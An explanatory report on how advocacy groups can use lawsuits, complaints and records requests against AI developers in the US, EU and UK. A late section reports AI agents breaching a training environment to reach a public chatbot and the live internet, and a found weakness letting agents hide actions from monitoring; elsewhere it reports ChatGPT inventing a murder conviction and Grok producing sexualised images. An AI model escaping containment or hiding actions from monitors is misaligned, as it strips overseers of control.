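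LASST also made the weaker argument that public pressure to regulate AI shows the state has a real interest, and cited its own long list of signatories as evidence of that pressure, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Popular laws can still violate the First Amendment. Who signed is more useful than how many did, since the list includes First Amendment scholars as well as child safety groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, filed a separate brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Judges have more reason to notice a free-speech organisation defending a disclosure law than another AI watchdog doing so.

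xAI's best precedent comes from another of Elon Musk's companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on contested subjects. The size of a dataset is much less of an opinion, so AB 2013 is easier to defend.

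The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the three judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions in which the court had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Questions at a hearing do not always predict the ruling, but LASST's lawyer and another of the brief's supporters had also thought California would probably win.

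The effect of a loss would depend on the judges' reasons. If they held that AB 2013 takes xAI's trade secrets or is too vague, most other transparency laws would be in little danger. If they applied strict scrutiny to factual disclosures in general, companies could use the ruling against SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Outside monitors could then lose their legal right to the safety frameworks and model reports they check. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would be safer, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

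Even a win for California might not protect SB 53. A safety framework contains a company's judgements about which dangers are serious and what would reduce them, so it is more like the reports in *X Corp.* than a list of datasets is. In the recent climate decision, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A developer could argue that a forecast of catastrophic risk is more like the reports the court blocked than those it allowed. California could answer that SB 53 mostly lets each company choose its own approach and then describe it.

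### Musk v. OpenAI

A small group can also use a lawsuit that it could never afford to bring itself. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company and its leaders, alleging that they had "stolen a charity" by building a for-profit business inside it.

Musk's standing was in doubt from early on, because a donor normally gives up control of a gift. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring. No written agreement limited how OpenAI could use Musk's money, and she called it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. But if they had, she wrote, fairness would favour an order preserving OpenAI's structure until a quick trial. She also stressed that the attorneys general did have standing. Lovely argued in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that this put more pressure on them to act.

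In December 2024, Encode asked to file an amicus brief supporting Musk's request to halt OpenAI's restructuring. It argued that if AI is about to transform the world, the public has a strong interest in keeping the technology under a charity that must put safety first. Musk was poorly placed to argue this because he owned a rival company. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to file another brief. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had told staff the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and had cited that control when recruiting them.

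The employees knew more than any outside group could, but a brief isn't sworn testimony. OpenAI couldn't question them under oath, so a judge can't treat their account as proof the way she could if they testified. Supporting Musk also had a downside for Encode, which became one of several nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed.

OpenAI had completed its restructuring, on terms agreed with the attorneys general, before Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit. On 18 May, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

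Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so neither the company nor its critics can fairly cite the result as proof either way.

The trial still gave outsiders a lot of evidence. *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, by Gold and Delouya, reports that the parties submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, including Brockman's personal diaries. In testimony that had become public in 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, described a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying, written before the board fired Altman in 2023. Until then, critics of the restructuring had to reconstruct that episode mostly from news reports.

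Musk's lawyers selected these documents on behalf of a competitor, looking for evidence about money and broken promises. The documents therefore show in detail how OpenAI's founders argued over control, but contain much less about how the company tests its models.

### Asking a court to unseal documents

Most documents that the two sides exchange in a lawsuit never become public. The public's right of access generally begins when someone files a document with the court, and the parties often ask the judge to seal sensitive filings. An outsider can object to the sealing. Being denied access gives the outsider standing, just as it does for someone whose records request an agency has refused.

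In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016), the leading example in the Ninth Circuit, a small watchdog intervened in a lawsuit between car owners and Chrysler to see sealed documents. The owners, who were suing over a faulty power system, had asked a judge to make Chrysler warn its customers, and both sides had filed documents about the request under seal. The trial judge required only "good cause" for secrecy, a fairly easy test. The Ninth Circuit held that if a motion is more than tangentially related to the merits of a case, the party that wants secrecy must give compelling reasons, supported by specific facts.

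A group that wants to see a sealed document in an AI case would normally take these steps:

1. Search the court's online docket for sealed entries and read the reasons that the parties gave for sealing them.
2. Ask the parties to release the document or publish a redacted version, which costs nothing and sometimes works.
3. File a motion to intervene for the limited purpose of unsealing, and identify each document by its docket number.
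4. Argue that the document bears on the merits, and offer to accept redactions of trade secrets and private people's details.

If the judge refuses, the group can usually appeal without waiting for the main case to end. Neither embarrassment nor the risk of more lawsuits is a good enough reason to keep a document secret. The need to protect working source code or instructions for disabling a model's safeguards probably would be.

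When a case settles privately, the court keeps what the parties had already filed, so another group can still ask the court to unseal it. The group often can't get the settlement agreement itself, because the parties usually don't have to file it.

### Suing before time runs out

The jury in Musk's case had to decide when he knew, or reasonably should have known, about the conduct he was suing over. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI argued that he was close enough to the company to have known far earlier. The cut-off dates were August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury agreed with OpenAI in less than two hours.

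Other claims have their own limits:

| Claim | Usual time limit |
|---|---|
| Unjust enrichment, as in Musk's case | 2 years |
| Breach of charitable trust, as in Musk's case | 3 years |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | 4 years |
| Penalties under the Clean Air Act | 5 years |
| A lawsuit over a federal records request | 6 years |
| Enforcement of a charitable trust by California's attorney general | 10 years |

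Time limits that depend on when a group learned of a breach are a problem for watchdogs, whose job is to notice breaches early. If a group publishes a report accusing a developer of a breach, the report shows that the group knew about it by that date. If it then spends years campaigning and petitioning officials, it may lose the right to sue. A petition to an attorney general doesn't normally pause the time limit, but the group can ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses it while they negotiate.

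A new breach generally starts a new limitation period, but continuing harm from an old breach often doesn't. A group that missed the deadline to sue over a company's original decision should therefore look for a later, separate violation. If it finds only an old breach of charitable trust, it may have to go back to the attorney general, who could still have several years left to act.

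## Complaints and collective actions in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European law gives public-interest organisations a formal role that US law mostly denies them. A group can complain to a regulator on behalf of someone whose data a company misused, and in some countries it can sue without finding such a person. It usually doesn't have to show that it was harmed itself, which a US federal court would require. But many of these rights only let a group complain to a regulator, which can take years to act.

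### Acting for people under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how companies and public bodies use information about identifiable people. Each EU country has an authority that enforces it, and so does Norway, which applies the regulation although it is not an EU member.

Under Article 80(1), a person can instruct a nonprofit to complain to an authority or go to court for them. The nonprofit must have public-interest aims in its statutes, be active in protecting people's data rights, and act for a real client, but it doesn't need members. In one of the many cases about website cookie banners that the Austrian privacy group noyb began in 2021, the Belgian Data Protection Authority stated that noyb could complain only for "an actual data subject or a natural person with an actual interest". A group that plans a complaint and then asks a colleague to sign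 it could lose on this point.

Article 80(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets each EU country allow advocacy groups to bring complaints and lawsuits without anyone's instruction, though not to claim compensation. Only some countries have done so. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v. vzbv* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German law that let a consumer federation sue Facebook's owner over its privacy practices without naming an affected user.

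### noyb's complaints about ChatGPT

Noyb, which the lawyer Max Schrems founded in 2017, has filed two complaints over false statements ChatGPT made about people. The first, filed with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying correction was impossible.

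The second complaint went to Norway's authority in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The same answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons.

The legal claim rests on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that isn't. In its complaint for Holmen, noyb treats OpenAI's general warning that its output may be inaccurate as an admission that the company can't comply. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about Holmen, and also suggested a fine.

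OpenAI could argue that a language model predicts words and contains no file on Holmen that anyone could correct. noyb accepted that a newer version of ChatGPT, which searches the web, was less likely to repeat the story. A general warning is still an inadequate response to an invented murder conviction, because the true details make the false ones more believable. It is harder to say what a "reasonable step" would be, since blocking a name is easy but also suppresses true statements, and retraining a model for each person who complains may be impractical.

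No authority has answered that question, because both complaints moved to Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main EU base. noyb had tried to avoid this rule in the Norwegian case by arguing that OpenAI's American company made the real decisions. noyb had found only 22 employees of the Dublin office on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer support.

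The Austrian authority first attempted conciliation, then decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* listed the complaint as pending two years and five months after filing. The Irish authority had taken over Holmen's complaint by June 2025, and noyb listed that complaint as pending after a year and eight months.

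Ireland's Data Protection Commission can close a complaint without deciding the legal question it raises. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint made to the Dutch data protection authority in October 2023, which said OpenAI had not properly answered a request for the complainant's personal data, including any used for training. The complaint took six months to reach the Irish commission, which took almost six more to write to OpenAI. The company then supplied some data but said it had no index for finding everything about a given person in its training data. It offered to filter the person's verified details out of future training. When the complainant didn't reply to a letter asking whether they were satisfied, the commission treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn.

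Italy's authority acted without waiting for Ireland, and its experience suggests that a quick temporary order can achieve more than a fine. In 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT, and within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and age checks. It fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. By then, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

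noyb's record against Meta is also mixed. In June 2024 it filed 11 complaints about Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts, and it now lists six as lost and five as pending. Yet that same month Meta agreed with the Irish authority to pause the plan, and it didn't resume for almost a year. By then it had given users clearer notices and an easier way to object. The complaints probably added to the pressure, though the Irish authority was already negotiating with Meta.

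### A Dutch foundation's case against xAI

Going straight to a national court can be much faster. In late December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, let users edit posted pictures with xAI's chatbot, Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that began in 1995 as a hotline for reporting child abuse images, sued xAI and two X companies in Amsterdam on 24 February 2026. Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests if its statutes cover those interests. Such suits normally have to meet demanding requirements, but a judge can apply a lighter version when the aim is idealistic. In its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026), Offlimits argued for the lighter version because it wasn't seeking damages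 and had no financial interest in the case.

The judge held in Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026) that a foundation bringing a public-interest case need not name the people it speaks for or prove that there are enough of them. Dutch law requires claimants to try to negotiate before suing, and the companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough. The judge rejected this objection because they answered its letter of 4 February only after it sued.

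xAI's lawyers had "categorically" denied that Grok could still produce sexual images of real people without their consent, but on 9 March, three days before the hearing, Offlimits used Grok to make such a video from a photograph. The companies also told the court that perfect compliance was technically impossible, which was hard to reconcile with their claim that the safeguards worked. They argued that users made the images, but the judge held that xAI controlled the tool and was therefore the right party to prevent them.

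The judge banned xAI from generating images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing child abuse images in the Netherlands. She also ordered X not to offer Grok on its platform while the violations continued. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, if it does not comply. Offlimits' lawyer told Tech Policy Press, in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, that the companies had to stop generating undressing images of Dutch people for all users, not only those in the Netherlands.

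The case took 30 days from summons to ruling. The Data Protection Commission (2026) had opened its own inquiry into the images on X a week before Offlimits sued. The ruling is provisional, so a court hearing the full case could reach a different result. Offlimits also had the unusual advantages of decades of relevant work, illegal images to point to and a test it could repeat at its desk. A group worried about a model's ability to design weapons would have neither such images nor such a test.

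Collecting a penalty may also be difficult. Pi and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has not paid its GDPR fines and has no base or assets in the EU. Offlimits is better placed to collect because one of the defendants is X's Irish company.

### The Representative Actions Directive

Since June 2023, an EU directive has required every member state to let approved organisations, called "qualified entities", sue companies on behalf of consumers. They can seek an order stopping a practice, redress such as compensation or refunds, or both. To have a practice stopped, they don't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless. The directive covers breaches of 68 EU laws, including the GDPR and, since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, according to Matheson's *The Representative Actions Directive and the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*.

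A group that wants to sue in other member states must meet common criteria. It must be a nonprofit that has publicly worked to protect consumers for at least 12 months, and its statutes must show a legitimate interest in protecting them. It must also be independent of businesses with a stake in the lawsuit and publish where its money generally comes from. In 2024, noyb obtained approval in Austria and Ireland, which lets it sue across the EU. Each country sets its own criteria for groups that sue only at home. Germany, for instance, requires a consumer association to have either 75 individual members or three member organisations, so a typical AI watchdog would not qualify.

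The losing side generally pays the winner's costs. The directive requires governments to ensure that costs don't stop qualified entities from suing, but lets them choose how, for example through grants or lower court fees. If a country allows outside investors to fund claims for compensation, those investors can't be competitors of the defendant or influence the case in ways that harm consumers' interests. Ireland generally forbids funding other people's lawsuits for profit, so a group suing there has to rely mostly on donations.

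An advocacy group that has the right to sue can still lose. In May 2025, days before Meta was due to start training AI on users' public posts, a German consumer group asked a Cologne court for an urgent order to stop it. No one disputed the group's right to sue, but the court refused the order. Its preliminary view was that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and had done enough to protect users.

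### Complaining under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties start in stages. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a regulation that amended the act on 27 July 2026, delaying some duties and adding two bans. The dates that matter most to outside monitors are now these:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
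| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine those developers; the public's right to complain; collective actions under the directive |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, which were due in August 2026 |

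Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products under the act. The complainant doesn't need to have suffered harm. The authority must take the complaint into account, as Future of Life Institute's *Article 85* sets out, but the article sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. The GDPR is stronger because it lets complainants take a data protection authority to court if it ignores their complaint for three months.

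The complaint right also does not extend to the office that oversees frontier developers. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the European Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including the duties to assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable ones. The Commission does this through its AI Office. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a right to complain to that office about the model's developer, but advocacy groups have no equivalent right. They can still write to the AI Office, or persuade a national authority to ask the Commission to act, though the authority may ask only when it needs the help for its own work.

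Advocacy organisations are better placed to complain about finished products. According to the Future of Life Institute's annotated text, the July amendments gave the AI Office exclusive competence over some AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms. Offlimits could therefore try complaining to the AI Office about Grok on X under the ban that took effect on 2 December.

A collective action over a missed safety assessment would be riskier. The developer would argue that the Commission's exclusive powers rule out private suits, and that the duty protects the public in general, whereas the directive protects consumers. The organisation could reply that the directive lists the whole AI Act, with no exception for the chapter on general-purpose models. Both arguments are plausible, and the courts have not yet decided between them.

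An organisation still can't compel the Commission to investigate a developer or to reveal what it finds. It also can't demand the developer's full safety framework. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send their frameworks to the AI Office, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to deal with the risks. SB 53 requires developers to publish more, but it gives regulators much less power to question them than EU law does.

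### EU documents, the Ombudsman and the courts

Some of the Commission's documents are available on request. Under a 2001 regulation, anyone who lives in the EU, and any organisation registered there, can ask its institutions for documents without giving a reason. The institution has 15 working days to answer and can take 15 more. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court.

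The Commission can withhold documents whose release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them. A developer's risk report would probably fall under both exceptions. Advocacy organisations have a better chance of obtaining minutes of lobbying meetings and comments on draft guidelines.

The applicant can also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Complaining is free and requires no personal stake, but the Ombudsman can only recommend changes. In November 2025 she found fault with how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals, including one that weakened companies' sustainability reporting duties. Campaigners had complained that the Commission skipped its normal consultation and impact assessment. A group that thinks the Commission rushed its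 AI amendments could complain on similar grounds, though the law would stay in force even if the Ombudsman agreed.

Getting a court to strike down an EU law is much harder. Under the 1963 *Plaumann* test, a private party can challenge legislation only if it affects them because of qualities that set them apart from everyone else. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that EU climate targets were too weak and that climate change threatened their livelihoods. The Court of Justice ruled that they could not sue, because the fact that climate change affects each person differently did not set any of them apart. A group alleging that the EU had weakened its protection against dangerous AI would fail for the same reason. EU courts are at least as strict as American ones on this point.

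### The United Kingdom

The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, so a nonprofit can still represent someone who instructs it. But the government decided in 2021 not to let groups act without instructions. In *Lloyd v. Google* that year, the UK Supreme Court also stopped a claim on behalf of some 4 million iPhone users, because the claimant had not shown what each of them had lost. UK consumers can be included in a claim automatically only in competition cases, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution*. The British counterpart of the Offlimits case therefore has an individual claimant, the MP Jess Asato, who asked the High Court in July 2026 to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

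UK law makes it easier for groups to challenge the government in court. In judicial review, a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, and the claimant needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, successfully challenged British aid for a dam in Malaysia, although the decision to grant the aid hadn't harmed the group. The judges took into account the group's expertise, the importance of the issue and the likelihood that nobody else would sue. The US Supreme Court gives that last point no weight.

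The standing test still excludes some groups. In 2022 the High Court held that the Good Law Project, which brings cases on many subjects, had no standing to challenge how ministers had made pandemic appointments. The judges reasoned that a group can't give itself an interest in everything by writing broad aims into its constitution. A specialist AI watchdog would have a stronger claim to standing.

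Judicial review doesn't apply to private developers, so organisations have to challenge a public body's decision, such as a ministry's use of an algorithm. They must act promptly, and normally within three months of the decision. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged software that the Home Office used to sort visa applications, arguing that it discriminated by nationality. The Home Office scrapped the software before the hearing.

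The AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of a government department, so it must answer freedom of information requests. The department has 20 working days to respond and can refuse if finding the records would cost more than £600, or about 24 hours of staff time. A request for the terms on which one company gave access to one model should fall within that limit.

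The institute's test results would be harder to get, because the department could rely on exemptions for national security, confidential information and commercial interests. But to use the commercial exemption, it must show that release would be likely to cause harm and that secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. A US agency, by contrast, mainly has to show that the company keeps the information private. A requester in the UK can appeal to the Information Commissioner for free.

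Costs are the main danger in a British court. A group that loses a judicial review usually has to pay the government's lawyers as well as its own, which can cost tens of thousands of pounds. In a public-interest case, a judge can cap what the group would owe the government, but only after giving permission for the case to proceed, and the group must disclose its finances. The judge will normally also cap what the group can recover if it wins. A charity with £60,000 in the bank might reasonably drop a good claim because it couldn't survive losing. Dutch courts, by contrast, use a fixed scale, so the Amsterdam judge ordered the companies to pay Offlimits only €2,226.57 in costs. If Offlimits had lost, it would probably have owed a similar amount.

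### Who can use these rights

Approval requirements help prevent a company from setting up a "consumer group" to sue a rival, or a law firm from inventing one to collect fees. They also give judges less reason to worry about who is behind a lawsuit, because a public authority has already checked. But they favour established consumer organisations, few of which specialise in frontier AI, over new groups that do. An AI safety group may also struggle to show that it protects consumers when its main concern is a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

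A new group without approval would do best to start with an Article 85 complaint or a request for documents, neither of which puts it at risk of paying the other side's costs. If it finds a strong case, it can look for an affected person to represent under Article 80(1), or take its evidence to an approved organisation that can sue. In the second case, it would depend on that organisation's priorities, much as American groups depend on an attorney general's, but Europe has many such organisations, and a refusal from one doesn't bind the others.

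## What to ask a court to order when few companies lead the market

Anyone who sues a developer has to tell the court what order they want. A judge who accepts all of a group's evidence may still refuse an order that is too vague, too costly or too hard to supervise. The order's wording also determines whether outsiders can tell if the company obeyed. Plaintiffs in AI cases can choose among four main kinds of order.

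| Order | What the plaintiff has to prove | Who can check compliance | How a company could comply in form only | Prospects on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish specified information | A duty to disclose it, or statements that mislead without it | Anyone can see the document, but few can tell whether it is true | Publish something vague or unreadable | Good for plain facts, worse for contested opinions |
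| Submit to an outside auditor | A violation that the company could repeat unseen | The auditor, and the public if the reports come out | Choose a friendly auditor or restrict what it sees | Fair, if the order says what the auditor must test |
| Stop one defined practice | That the practice is unlawful and likely to continue | Often users, testers or customers | Rename the practice or move it to another product | Best, because the order matches the violation |
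| Stop developing more capable models | That development itself is unlawful and no lesser order would prevent the harm | Mainly the company's own staff | Call a new model an update, or improve the software around an old one | Poor |

### Disclosure and outside auditors

Companies can fight even a modest remedy, such as a disclosure order, for years. In 2006 a federal judge found that US tobacco companies had deceived the public about smoking and ordered them to publish corrective statements. The companies repeatedly appealed the wording, and the statements did not appear in newspapers and on television until 2017. If an AI developer delayed a correction for that long, people would probably have stopped using the model it concerned.

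An auditor can see what the public can't, but may still miss the problem. Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC required an outside privacy assessment every two years. The accounting firm PwC approved the company's privacy controls for a period in which Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement is a better model for AI because it set up a committee of three software experts who could read the company's source code and question its staff. Microsoft chose only one of the three directly.

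The order also has to be specific about what the company must do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data security programme, because that standard was too vague for a court to enforce. A group that wants an auditor for a frontier developer should therefore specify the tests, the records the auditor can see, the deadline for each report and what happens if a model fails.

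### The narrow order against Clearview AI

Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs copied from the internet. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several community groups sued it in an Illinois court. Illinois law forbids companies to collect face scans without consent and, unlike SB 53, lets the people affected sue. The judge rejected Clearview's free-speech argument for dismissing the case, and the two sides settled in May 2022.

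The resulting consent decree barred Clearview from offering its facial recognition products to the private market nationwide and banned it from Illinois for five years, according to Edelson, the law firm that represented the plaintiffs. The main terms, which had some exceptions, were specific enough for outsiders to test at least partly:

| Term | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| No access to the face database for most private companies and individuals in the US, permanently | Sales material, former staff and leaked customer lists |
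| No access for Illinois police or other public bodies for five years | Records requests to those bodies |
| No free trials for police officers without their employer's knowledge | Records requests to police departments |
| An online form that lets Illinois residents block searches for their faces, with $50,000 of adverts for it | Using the form, though this doesn't show that the block works |

No court is known to have found Clearview in breach of the decree, but this is only weak evidence of compliance because a private sale can stay secret. Clearview soon began offering businesses its face-matching software without the database, which the decree allowed. It also kept the photographs and went on selling to police in other states. The company said the settlement required no material change to its business because it had already stopped selling the database to private companies. The ACLU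 won a promise that would be hard to abandon quietly, but the settlement left most of Clearview's business intact.

### Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development

Florida began with narrower requests like these. In its complaint of 1 June 2026, the state accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety, among other claims. It doesn't ask the court to stop OpenAI from building anything, but seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and orders to stop misrepresenting the risks and to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13.

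On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that it would require the company to stop developing "any artificial intelligence models" without independent guardrails and approval, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention.

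Uthmeier's lawyers relied heavily on OpenAI's own warnings. They called the motion "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Altman had just told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could control them. But a company can support a rule for every developer without agreeing to an order that binds only itself. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

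In this motion, the state has some procedural advantages that an advocacy group would lack. Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing its consumer law needs to show only a clear legal right to the order, and that it can do so by showing it is likely to win at trial. A private plaintiff would normally also have to prove that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Florida judges can also excuse the state from posting a bond, the security that compensates a defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Businesses almost always have to post one, according to Jimerson Firm's *What is a temporary injunction and when can a business get one* (2026). A small nonprofit could not post a bond for even a tenth of what a halt could cost OpenAI. It would do better to seek a permanent injunction after trial, because that normally requires no bond.

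The main request has two serious weaknesses. It doesn't say who would approve a model or by what standard, and the order in *LabMD* failed because of the same problem. It also goes well beyond the deception Florida alleges. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to stop misleading them, but that wouldn't show that training a new model in another state is illegal. Tom's Hardware notes that the consumer law Uthmeier cites provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court said that a state may not use economic penalties to change a company's lawful conduct in other states.

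The request to keep minors off ChatGPT avoids both problems. An order to make the chatbot sound less human would be more vulnerable to an appeal on free-speech grounds. The free-speech defence is already in dispute in a lawsuit by the widow of a man who died in a shooting at Florida State University (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back in September, holding that she lacked jurisdiction over state claims that borrow a federal standard, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Florida had prepared for the attempt by stating in its complaint that it made no federal claims. The state judge had not ruled on the injunction by mid-November, Hindustan Times reported. On appeal, a Florida court would presume that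 the judge's decision was correct and reverse it only for a clear abuse of discretion or a clearly improper ruling. One of Florida's District Courts of Appeal (2019) applied that standard in an earlier case brought by the attorney general. The standard would help whichever side won before the trial judge, but an appeals court would probably review the limits on Florida's power over other states afresh, because they are a legal question.

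### What OpenAI's pause was worth

Three days before the motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models after an AI agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in its training environment. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

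OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after Florida filed, but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of its repairs. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

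The pause therefore seems to have achieved something, but OpenAI decided when the work was good enough, and for three weeks the public had no notice that training had restarted. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. A court order could have required advance notice and an outside check before training resumed, a much smaller request than a ban. Courts are also generally reluctant to drop a case because a defendant has stopped voluntarily, since the defendant could start again.

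### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

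The states want penalties and changes to the chatbot. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that those models are aligned with human values. This targets a more specific danger than Florida's motion does, but researchers have no agreed test for alignment, so OpenAI could write its own test and pass it. Eight judges could also set different standards, and OpenAI can't train a separate frontier model for each state.

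These requests may matter more as bargaining positions. In August, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. Florida and New Mexico rejected that deal, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. A similar settlement with OpenAI could protect children but drop the demand about self-improving models, which matters most to groups worried about catastrophe.

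### One company or five

When only a few companies build frontier models, an order against one of them mostly helps the others. Suppose a six-month halt costs a developer $1 billion in delayed sales, plus $4 billion if customers leave for rivals that kept going. An order against that developer alone would cost it $5 billion. If the order bound all the leading developers, most of those customers would have nowhere better to go, and the cost would fall to about $1 billion. The four nonprofits that sued in November named five defendants, so the order they seek would cover much of frontier development, and each company would have less reason to fear obeying it.

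An order holding each developer to its own best model would also fix the companies' places in the market, keeping the leader ahead for as long as it lasted. A single ceiling for everyone would be fairer, but the companies below it could keep competing to reach it. Either way, a judge would be setting industrial policy. An injunction normally binds only the defendants and those acting with them, so a new company that hired the defendants' researchers might not be bound by it.

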